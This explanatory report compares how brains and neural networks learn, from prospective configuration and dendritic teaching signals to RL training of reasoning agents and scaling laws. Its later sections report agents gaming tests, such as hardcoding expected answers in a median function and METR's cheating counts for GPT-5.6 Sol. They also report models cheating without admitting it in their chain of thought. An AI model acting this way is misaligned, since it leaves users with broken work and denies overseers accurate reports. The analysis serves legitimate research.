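Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that strong feedback is an advantage rather than just a poor imitation of backpropagation. In their theory, prospective configuration, a network first settles into the activity that would have given the right answer. Its weights then change to make that activity more likely next time.

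In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. The bear should lower its expectation of the sound and keep its expectation of the smell.

In a minimal version, the sight of the river has a value of 1 and activates one hidden neuron, which predicts both the sound and the smell. All three weights start at 1, so both predictions are 1. To correct the sound prediction, backpropagation lowers both the weight from the hidden neuron to the sound and the weight from the sight to the hidden neuron. The second change also weakens the smell prediction, which was correct.

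Under prospective configuration, the network holds the sound at 0 and the smell at 1, as the bear experienced them. The hidden neuron's activity h then settles where the total mismatch with the sight, the sound and the smell is smallest:

(h − 1)² + (h − 0)² + (h − 1)²

The minimum is at h = 2/3. Each weight then changes to reduce the remaining mismatch at its own connection. The hidden neuron is now less active, so the weight from it to the smell increases to compensate.

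| | Sound | Smell |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before learning | 1 | 1 |
| What the bear experiences | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction after one step of backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Prediction after one step of prospective configuration | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The step sizes here are 0.2 for backpropagation and 0.5 for prospective configuration, so that the prediction of the sound falls by about the same amount in both. Backpropagation would eventually restore the prediction of the smell, but the bear might have to act before then.

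In simulations by Song and colleagues, networks trained this way also learned faster from single examples and forgot less when they alternated between two sets of clothing images. The researchers compared the theory with an experiment in which people moved a stick while a force pushed it off course. The force pushed one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. After a break without forces, some people had a trial that paired the red background with the force previously used for blue. This changed how they responded to the next blue background, although the trial had shown no blue.

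A small network using prospective configuration reproduced this result. The familiar force activated the network's hidden neuron for the blue context, so the connections from that neuron could change. The same network trained by backpropagation did not, because nothing in the input activated that neuron.

This shows that the theory can explain the behaviour, but more abstract statistical models had already explained it. A backpropagation network with some memory of earlier trials might also do better than the simple one in the comparison. Prospective configuration is still optimisation, because it uses gradient descent, first on the neurons' activity and then on the weights, to reduce the mismatches between connected neurons.

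### Learning from random changes

A brain could also estimate which changes help by trying them. It would keep a random change that was followed by a better result, and make the opposite change if the result was worse. García Fernández and colleagues favour this explanation because neurons are noisy, and the noise could constantly produce small changes to test.

Changing a weight slightly and measuring how the loss changes can approximate gradient descent. For example, the one-weight network from the start of the report has a loss of (2w − 6)². At w = 0, the loss is 36 and the slope is −24. Raising w by 0.1 lowers the loss to 33.64, a change of −2.36. Dividing this change by 0.1 gives an estimated slope of −23.6, using only two measurements of the loss and no calculus.

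When several weights change at once, it is harder to work out how much each one affected the loss. Suppose the true slopes for two weights are −24 and 0. If both weights go up, the loss falls, and the method estimates both slopes at about −24. If the first goes up and the second goes down, the estimates are about −24 and 24. Over many trials the errors cancel and the averages approach −24 and 0, but the more weights there are, the more trials this takes. Learning this way would be extremely slow if the brain had to test each of its roughly 100 trillion connections against a single result.

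The biological version is called three-factor learning. When the neurons on both sides of a synapse are active, the synapse keeps a temporary trace of it. A chemical signal such as dopamine then reports whether things went better or worse than expected:

change in synapse = trace × signal

The trace narrows the problem by allowing only recently active synapses to change. Models of this kind have reproduced aspects of how birds learn songs. Engineers have also trained artificial networks with up to a billion weights by measuring the effects of small changes to the weights instead of using backpropagation. But they tested the weights separately on large amounts of parallel hardware, and a brain has no obvious equivalent.

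### Looking for error signals in animals

These proposals make different predictions about the signals neurons receive. If the brain broadcasts one signal, all the neurons it reaches should respond to an error in the same way. If the brain uses something closer to backpropagation, neurons that helped should receive a different signal from those that caused the error. Researchers normally can't check this because they don't know what each neuron contributes to a skill.

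Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this problem by choosing how the neurons would affect the task. In each of six mice, they selected two groups of four or five neurons from the same small region of cortex. A computer rotated a striped pattern on a screen according to the difference in activity between the groups, and the mouse earned a reward when the pattern reached a target angle. Activity in one group therefore reduced the error, while activity in the other increased it.

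The researchers used a microscope to record activity near each neuron's cell body and further out on its main dendrite. The two signals usually rise and fall together, so they calculated how large a dendritic signal to expect from each signal near the cell body. If they expected 5 and measured 7, the difference of 2 was the part of the dendritic signal that the cell body's activity didn't explain.

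Dendritic signals in the helpful neurons were relatively large when the error was shrinking, while those in the harmful neurons were relatively large when it was growing. This pattern appeared in all six mice, and a single broadcast signal would not produce it. As the mice learned, the helpful neurons kept up their activity and the harmful ones became less active. When the researchers activated other neurons that inhibit the dendrites, the opposite signals disappeared and the mice learned less well.

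In McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, senior researcher Mark Harnett calls this the first biological evidence of neuron-specific instruction in the cortex. The opposite signals in the two groups are strong evidence that the feedback is specific, but there is less evidence that it drives learning. The inhibition also made the neurons less active overall, which may be why learning suffered. Francioni and colleagues say it is unclear how much the dendritic activity changes synapses and how much it helps the mouse control the pattern at that moment. The signals also differ from standard backpropagation because they tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking rather than its size.

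A second experiment makes the question of control more pressing. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) trained mice to lick a left or right spout, depending on a sound. They then moved both spouts to the right, so that the left spout partly blocked the tongue's old path to the right one. On trials that called for the right spout, the typical share of licks that aimed right but hit the left spout rose from 6% to 42%. The mice gradually learned a new movement.

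The mice corrected themselves after only some of these errors. A pure error signal should appear whether or not a correction follows, but the researchers found dendritic activity specific to the corrections. This fits the idea that dendrites help to carry out a correction. The activity could still be a teaching signal, because a successful correction is useful information about what to do next time. The study also concerned a different part of the cortex, and the researchers recorded dendrites and cell bodies on alternate days instead of comparing them within the same neuron.

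Even the brain's widespread chemical signals now look less uniform. Brown and colleagues found a dopamine signal in mice that rises when the animal moves towards a goal and falls when it moves away. This signal is separate from dopamine's response to reward, according to Technology Networks' *Dopamine Encodes Direction Errors To Steer Behavior*. Noradrenaline, another chemical messenger, comes largely from a tiny cluster of cells in the brainstem. SciTechDaily's *Researchers Map the Brain’s Mysterious “Blue Place” and Discover a Record-Breaking Neuron* reports that cells near the top of the cluster connect mainly to the cortex and forebrain, and became active when mice changed their choices after a bad outcome. Cells near the bottom connect to the brainstem and spinal cord.

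These signals still reach far too many neurons to give each its own error. But several signals with different content and destinations would make learning from noise easier, since the brain would have to separate the effects of fewer synapses for each signal. The brain may well combine such signals with more specific feedback in dendrites.

### Comparing the results of learning

Even without knowing how the brain learns, researchers can also ask whether training changes it as gradient descent would change a network. *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar, 2026) compared three monkeys trained to recognise eight objects with three untrained monkeys, using recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing.

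In the trained monkeys, a typical recording site was 63% more selective between objects, and a simple classifier identified the objects more accurately from the recordings. These changes were much smaller than the improvement in the monkeys' behaviour, so most of the learning probably happened elsewhere. The researchers found no significant difference for a set of new objects, which they tested in one monkey from each group.

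They then used gradient descent to train 660 versions of existing image networks on the same 800 pictures. Of these, 208 recognised the objects about as well as the monkeys did. In 59 of the 208, the layer that best matched this part of the cortex had changed by a similar amount on all three measures.

Gradient descent can therefore produce changes like those in the cortex. But the other 149 networks learned the task equally well without matching the cortex on every measure, so the match also depends on a network's design and training settings. A brain that used noise or prospective configuration to improve at the task might change in much the same way. The study supports describing this kind of learning as optimisation, but doesn't show that neurons compute gradients.

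### What optimisation leaves out

In 2021, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh argued that the comparison with optimisation is useful but incomplete. Vaccar, in *Does the brain learn in the same way that machines learn?*, describes three observations that they say optimisation doesn't readily explain:

- **Variability:** the way neural activity varies from moment to moment is inflexible and changes little during learning. An optimiser that could freely adjust every connection might be expected to change it.
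- **Several processes at once:** even simple tasks involve more than one kind of learning. Someone using a computer mouse that sends the pointer off to one side may deliberately aim the other way while a slower, unconscious adjustment develops.
- **Unrelated changes:** large changes in brain activity occur during learning that aren't specific to the task. Changes in alertness might be one source.

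A defender of the optimisation view could reply that the brain optimises several scores under biological constraints. This is probably true, but each extra score makes the theory harder to test unless researchers can specify it in advance.

One of the authors, Aaron Batista, also said that an artificial system usually does one thing very well, whereas the brain runs many processes at once. His description of artificial systems is now out of date, since one language model can translate, write programs and solve mathematics problems. But developers still choose each stage of the model's training and the score used in it, while nobody chose the brain's scores and researchers don't have a list of them.

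### A child's words and a model's tokens

The most commonly mentioned difference in learning is the amount of data. Estimates based on recordings in homes suggest that children hear between 2 million and 7 million words a year, or 24 million to 84 million by the age of 12. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words at a typical three quarters of a word per token. That is roughly 300,000 times the higher estimate for a 12-year-old.

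In the BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train language models on an amount of text closer to what a child encounters. The main category allows up to 100 million words, and a separate one allows up to 10 million. Since 2025 the rules have also limited models to ten passes through the data, because earlier entrants could make up for a small dataset by repeating it many times.

On the challenge's own tests, which mostly cover grammar and basic language understanding, the best entries in the first year outscored models trained on trillions of words. A network can therefore learn much of a language's grammar from about as many words as a child hears. Much of the larger models' extra data probably goes towards the broad knowledge and problem-solving ability that these small models lack. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones.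 That year, entries that used more computation tended to do better, and no entry that learned from both images and text beat the organisers' baseline models.

Hosseini and colleagues (2024) asked whether brain alignment also depends on huge amounts of text. They trained versions of GPT-2 on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and used each to predict fMRI recordings of people reading sentences. The version trained on 100 million words did nearly as well as the one trained on 1 billion. So the fact that networks usually train on far more words than people encounter doesn't by itself show that they must represent language differently. But word meanings account for much of this kind of score, so the 100-million-word version may have done well partly because that much text is enough to learn them.

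Word counts also leave out most of what a child learns from. In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of six months and two years, and on what people said to the child. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the matching picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It learned these links without built-in knowledge of language, although it still understood far less than a two-year-old.

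Shah and colleagues describe studies that test a language model at several points during training, to see whether its abilities with numbers, language and reasoning develop in the same order as a child's. A similar order would be more informative than a similar final score, but some of the similarity could arise because any learner picks up easy things first.

### Learning after training

People keep learning throughout their lives, whereas most language models in use in 2026 have fixed weights. Developers could keep training a model as people use it, but new learning can overwrite old learning, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

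A network with two weights can lose an old answer while learning a new one. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1, so it correctly outputs 2 for the input (1, 1). It is then trained only on a new example, the input (1, 0) with the answer 3. Because the second input is 0, only w₁ changes, rising to 3. The network now gets the new example right but outputs 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would have given both correct answers, but training on the new example alone leaves w₂ at 1.

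Mixing old examples with new ones would solve this problem, and the brain may do something similar. According to a long-standing theory, the hippocampus stores recent events quickly and replays them, often during sleep, so that the cortex can absorb them gradually. Developers can also mix in old data, but repeating much of a large model's training for every new fact is expensive.

More selective methods are improving. In 2025, Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then retested it on older questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, by 71% when they trained only a small set of added weights, and by 11% when they updated only the memory entries most relevant to the new facts. This doesn't show that a model could keep learning this way for years.

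Some companies already update their models based on how people use them. In 2025, the company behind the programming tool Cursor said it was retraining its code-suggestion model several times a day, using data on which suggestions people accepted. This works for a narrow task with a quick, clear signal of success. For a general assistant, success is harder to measure, and frequent changes to the weights could invalidate earlier safety tests.

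Most deployed models therefore retain new information as text. They can use what is in the prompt, save notes or search through files without changing their weights. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest how much managing this information well can help. Notes work well for facts and instructions, but may work less well for skills that are hard to put into words. For example, a person can read full instructions for riding a bicycle and still need to practise.

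### Differences in the route and in the skill

Some of these differences concern only how a system acquired a skill. If a brain learned arithmetic from noisy trial and error and a network learned the same procedure by backpropagation, they would have acquired the same skill in different ways, just as division and gradient descent can both lead to y = 3x. The amount of data also concerns only how the skill was acquired, unless it changes what the system can do, for example because a model has read about rare facts that no person would come across.

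Other differences remain after training. Even if two systems do equally well on the first day, one that can learn from a single mistake without forgetting what it knew has an ability that one with fixed weights and no notes lacks. This matters for long jobs, in which a person gradually gets to know the work.

But a lack of lasting learning doesn't rule out humanlike thought. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new memories of events. He could still hold a conversation, reason and use what he had learned earlier in life. Over several days, he also got better at tracing shapes in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising.

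## Reasoning models and agents in use

A language model with fixed weights can still improve an answer as it works, because everything it writes becomes part of its next input. Reasoning models use their chain of thought to try approaches and check them. Agents also run programs or open files, receive the results as text, and act again. People are therefore using a system made up of the network, the text it has built up, and the software that carries out its actions. This system can search for a good answer even if the network itself doesn't search.

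### How a loop can search

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a function that should return the median of a list. The median is the middle value once the list is sorted, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. The project has two tests, which check that the function returns 2 for the list 3, 1, 2 and 2.5 for the list 4, 1, 3, 2. The existing code doesn't sort the list and fails both tests.

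The agent's software gives the network the request, the code and the available commands. The network writes a command to run the tests, and the software runs them and adds the results to the network's input. The network then writes a change to the code, runs the tests again, and continues until they pass.

| Round | What the code does | Result for 3, 1, 2 | Result for 4, 1, 3, 2 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
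| Start | Takes the middle item, or the later of two middle items | 1 | 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 1 | Sorts the list, then does the same | 2 | 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 2 | Also averages the two middle items if the length is even | 2 | 2.5 | 2 of 2 |

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, write one turn of such a loop as follows:

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ)

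oₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | hₜ, aₜ)

The history hₜ contains the request and all the actions and results so far. The network π gives probabilities for the next action, and the software draws the action aₜ from them. The environment P then returns an observation oₜ₊₁, such as a test result, which becomes part of the history.

The loop as a whole does direct optimisation, because it produces several candidates, scores them by the number of tests they pass, and keeps the best. The network may be doing only amortised optimisation at each step. Programmers often fix this kind of mistake by sorting the list, so a network trained on their code could suggest that without comparing alternatives. The test program does the scoring, and a simple rule, such as keeping any change that makes more tests pass, is enough to act on the score.

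Repeated attempts help even without feedback. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An agent can do better than this because it uses the results of each attempt to guide the next. After round 1, for example, only the list with an even length still gives the wrong answer.

The objective of this search is in the test file, where anyone can read or change it. If the programmer changed the second expected answer from 2.5 to 3, the same agent could stop after round 1. In the Sokoban agent, by contrast, the same weights encoded both the search and its preferences.

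A reasoning model without tools has to check its own attempts. To find a positive whole number x for which x² + x = 56, it might try 6, get 42, and then try 7. The same network produces the guesses and the checks, so the search is only as reliable as its checks. But it guesses and checks in separate passes, and checking a number is easier than finding it.

The loop also provides the sequential steps that a single forward pass lacks. The 50% time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives a rough idea of how much this adds. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure for GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes without a chain of thought. METR (2026) gave three estimates for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, working as an agent, and the lowest was 11.3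 hours. The two studies used different tasks, so the gap is only suggestive.

A human programmer would probably also run the tests, read the errors and change the code. The person and the agent follow broadly the same procedure, but may come up with each change in very different ways.

### Training on answers a program can check

Language models produce some of this written checking after pre-training alone, because the human writing they learn from contains it. Developers make it more common through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a program can check the results of many reasoning tasks, so training on them doesn't have to rely on human preferences. The program typically gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

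The usual method, which compares several attempts at each problem, gives every attempt an advantage that determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of everything in it:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Suppose also that 8 attempts included a check and 3 of those were right, while only 1 of the other 8 was. The advantages add up to about 2.3 for the attempts with a check and about −2.3 for the others. Training therefore makes checking more likely, even though the reward was only for being right.

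DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 in this way. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), the company rewarded the model for correct answers and for following the required format but didn't grade its reasoning, and the model developed habits such as checking its own work. For an agent, the reward usually comes at the end of the task, so training favours any sequence of actions that ends in success.

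### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out those a model already had. The answer affects how humanlike we should expect the model's reasoning to be, because methods learned in pre-training probably came from human writing, while those created by reinforcement learning may be shaped more by what scores well.

The main evidence that the reasoning abilities were already in the base model, before reinforcement learning, comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. After reinforcement learning, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises from 5%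 to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models did better with many. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers checked 25 of the hardest problems the base model had solved, they found valid reasoning for 24. But a correct answer that appears once in a hundred attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right.

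Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the token choices responsible for the improvement from reinforcement learning. Their base model solved 10.0% of 120 competition problems on the first attempt, compared with 19.3% for the trained version. They then let the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and raised the score to 18.4%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, alone raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%.

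The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning once it was steered in the right direction. But the 4% of tokens that were replaced may account for much of the skill, since each one affects everything that follows. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't have the same effect.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for new abilities. The researchers invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen it in training. On one family of these puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights failed in all of its 128 attempts at each problem. Training with a pass-or-fail reward achieved nothing, because if every attempt fails, every advantage is zero. The researchers therefore first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to pass or fail. For about 450 more training steps,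 the model solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Then it suddenly improved, and eventually solved all the new puzzles in that family.

The two results are compatible, because what a model can learn depends on whether its better attempts ever earn more reward than its worse ones. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried another way to make this happen, by showing models a few worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability before each round of reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points after ordinary training. However, a teacher supplied the worked solutions, so reinforcement learning wasn't the only source of the new methods.

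The disagreement is also partly about the word "new". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practising solvable steps can produce chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. If a solution needs ten steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole solution succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Raising each step's success rate to 90% raises that of the whole solution to about 35%. The model can then solve a problem it almost never solved before, even though none of the individual steps is new.

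These combinations have limits. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. The models then solved problems with more numbers and with arrangements they hadn't practised. But *OMEGA* (2025) found that accuracy mostly stayed near zero on mathematics problems that needed a different kind of strategy from those in training.

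Training appears to improve agents more over a series of actions than at single steps. Zhu and colleagues found that trained agents beat their base models at every number of attempts they tested. Yet in the same situation, the trained model chose the better next action in only 46.8% of cases on a programming task and 42.8% in a simple grid game. When the researchers inserted a mistake first, these figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. The trained agents were better at recovering from errors, and they lost much or all of their advantage when they had only a few turns.

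Most of these experiments used small open models and far less training than the largest companies can afford. They show that reinforcement learning can do either, but they don't show how much of a leading model's ability comes from each.

### When cheating changes the result

Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation point out that the tools that let an agent check its work can also help it cheat. For example, if a function that computes medians is tested on the lists 3, 1, 2 and 4, 1, 3, 2, an agent could add a line that returns 2 for the first list and another that returns 2.5 for the second. Both tests would pass, but the function would still be wrong for most other lists.

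METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It defined cheating as any attempt to score better by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. Its estimated time horizon depended greatly on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
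|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

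Other models cheat too. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five leading models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks. On a different test, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, and reports that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help. This variation suggests that cheating depends on how developers train and instruct a model, and isn't a fixed consequence of reinforcement learning.

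### What cheating shows about an internal objective

An agent that writes the expected answers into its code is pursuing the score instead of the task, so its training didn't reliably make it do what the programmer wanted. But we can't tell from this behaviour what, if anything, the network represents as its goal. It might have written the same code because it learned a heuristic for making error messages disappear, because it represents passing the tests as an objective and chooses actions that achieve it, because it misunderstood the request, or because it wants a high reward for its own sake.

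Changing the situation can distinguish between some of the explanations. If the programmer says that only results on new lists will count, an agent that misunderstood should fix the function, while one that follows a fixed habit may still write in the answers. An agent that represents the score as its objective should change its methods whenever the scoring changes, but an agent with a flexible enough set of heuristics could do the same.

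### Reward as a cause of behaviour

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner, a researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argues that a network trained to earn reward does not necessarily adopt reward as its goal. In his view, reward shapes the network by strengthening the computations that led to it.

In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to recognise the rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. Later, the robot learns that the button exists and that pressing it would change its own behaviour. Turner sees no reason why it would then want to press the button, because the training strengthened computations about rubbish, not about the button.

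The training rule supports part of this argument. For a single action, it is roughly:

change in weights = step size × advantage × slope of the action's log probability

Reward enters the training update only through the advantage, which acts as a multiplier. The network doesn't have to receive the reward as an input, and nobody has to calculate it after training. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes with it, such as a clean floor when a robot is rewarded for cleaning. But the update could still produce a network that values reward, since that would be another way to earn it.

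Turner now considers such a network more likely than he did in 2022. One of his arguments was that a system early in training has no concept of reward and so can't pursue it. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so the later training could strengthen reasoning about it. He still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce a system that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

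In a later essay, Turner separates that preference from what agents usually do, which is to find unintended ways to satisfy a test. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model could alter its own reward function but did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that tampering was rare in that setting, but weaker evidence about motives, because a model could also take ordinary actions for the sake of reward. Turner acknowledges that nobody has a reliable test for whether a model is doing that.

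The argument also applies to some systems better than others. The 2022 essay covers methods that adjust a network's behaviour directly, without a model of the environment. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner suggests in a footnote that the important factor is probably how much of a system's computation goes into searching while it runs.

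Agents can optimise while in use, because their loop may search for a long time. A coding agent that keeps whatever passes more tests is optimising the test score, even if the network inside it has no such goal. That score is different from the reward used in training, and the programmer can change it by editing the tests.

### Reading the chain of thought

Turner points out that an agent's chain of thought may not reveal its goal, even when it mentions getting a higher reward. The mention could be a loose way of talking about doing well, or a repetition of how people write about AI. It could also refer to reward as a means to something else, or as an end in itself.

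Training gives another reason to be cautious about assuming that a model's written reasoning produced its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) notes that a reward based only on the final answer doesn't require the model to reach that answer through the reasoning it writes. Researchers can test whether it did by changing or removing part of the text and seeing whether the answer changes. The text is more likely to matter when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing out its steps.

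Models sometimes admit to cheating. In a small student experiment, *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, agents given an impossible sorting task often admitted they were taking a dishonest route. But in the UK institute's tests, models often cheated without reasoning about it in their chain of thought and didn't reliably report it when asked, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They Cheat* (2026). The absence of an admission therefore shows very little, though an admission is useful evidence of cheating. Penalising admissions in training could make them rarer without reducing the cheating, which is one reason METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the chain of thought.

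### Evidence from everyday work

Agents have also caused real security incidents while pursuing the goals of an evaluation. These incidents show that this behaviour can occur outside a simulation, but nobody can rerun them with one thing changed, as they could with an experiment. Outsiders also often depend on the developers' own accounts.

Data from everyday use have similar problems. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. The companies chose what to measure and publish, and real tasks often have unclear goals or involve a person who steps in to help. The comparison therefore shows that benchmark results don't transfer directly to ordinary work, but it can't show why.

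One likely reason is that much ordinary work has no test to check whether it was done well. In November 2026, METR added tasks that require more judgement, such as designing new evaluations for AI systems. Its staff didn't consider any of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tasks like this are hard to use in reinforcement learning because a program can't easily score the results. An agent has the same problem while it works, because it can try more candidates but can't determine which one to keep without a good score.

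## What changes as networks grow, and what can be predicted

Developers have to choose a network's size and training data before they know what it will be able to do. They usually train smaller networks first and extrapolate from them. This works well for predicting the loss, less well for predicting success on a particular task, and worst for predicting how a network will behave, such as whether it will resemble a person or fail in a consistent way.

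### A formula for the loss

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses. Researchers call a formula of this kind a scaling law:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an enormous network with unlimited text, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few weights and too little text. With the values that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the formula is:

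L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99, and most of the avoidable loss comes from training on too little text. Using about the same computation, the team then trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the weights but 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

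That difference raises the typical probability of the right token only from 13.6% to 14.4%, yet Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most of the tasks the team tried. The formula correctly implied that Chinchilla, the smaller model, would predict text better, but not which tasks it would do better on.

In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data they had recovered from the original paper's charts. They got noticeably different values, including 1.82 for E instead of 1.69. Their version still gives Chinchilla a lower loss, 1.97 against 2.00.

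The form of the law has therefore lasted better than its numbers, which depend on the text, the tokeniser and the network's design. DeepSeek-V4 uses only a small part of its weights for any one token, so it isn't obvious whether N should count all the weights or only those used. The formula also covers only pre-training, and much of what a current model can do depends on the reinforcement learning that follows.

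### From the loss to a task score

Success on a task can change much more abruptly than the loss. If an answer needs ten correct steps, a model that gets each step right 65% of the time succeeds about 1% of the time. At 80% per step, it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60%. Accuracy per step rose by 15 points each time, but someone who looked only at the final answers would see little progress and then a large jump.

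In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict it. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these sudden improvements came from how the tests were scored. Most had appeared on tests that gave credit only for a perfect answer or for picking the right option. When they gave partial credit, for example for each correct digit of a sum, the same models' scores rose smoothly with model size.

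This explains the shape of many curves, but a sum with one wrong digit is still useless to someone who needs the total. A smooth measure is also easier to find after a leap than before it. Some leaps remain under either kind of scoring. Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models performed no better than chance until their pre-training loss fell below a certain value.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 30% and the strongest wrong option 25%, while a larger model gives them 35% and 40%. The larger model gives the right option a higher probability than the small model does, but it chooses the wrong one.

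Careful forecasts can still be accurate. In late 2024, Bhagia and colleagues used a model's size and amount of training data to predict its loss on the right answers to a test, then used that loss to predict its accuracy. They fitted both steps on small models and predicted the accuracy of models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights to within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tests. The small models needed about 1% of the computation of the large ones. But when Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published data on a wider range of tasks, they found predictable trends in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the set-up could alter a trend completely.

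Forecasts are therefore most useful within one family of models trained the same way. Size alone can be misleading across families. In the pattern puzzles that Pinier and colleagues used, Phi-4, with 14 billion weights, solved 82.0%, while Qwen2.5 solved 74.5% in its 32-billion-weight version and 54.0% in its 72-billion-weight version.

Performance is hardest to forecast on tests where every available model scores close to zero, because those scores are consistent with almost any later rise. Language models scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Fine-tuning small models on the task can partly address this problem by making the ability appear earlier. Snell and colleagues (2024) used this method and could sometimes predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability.

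### Language models and the brain's language network

If brain alignment rose steadily with network size, we could extrapolate it to larger networks. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies during training. They compared models of eight sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at 34 points during training. All the models were trained on the same roughly 300 billion tokens.

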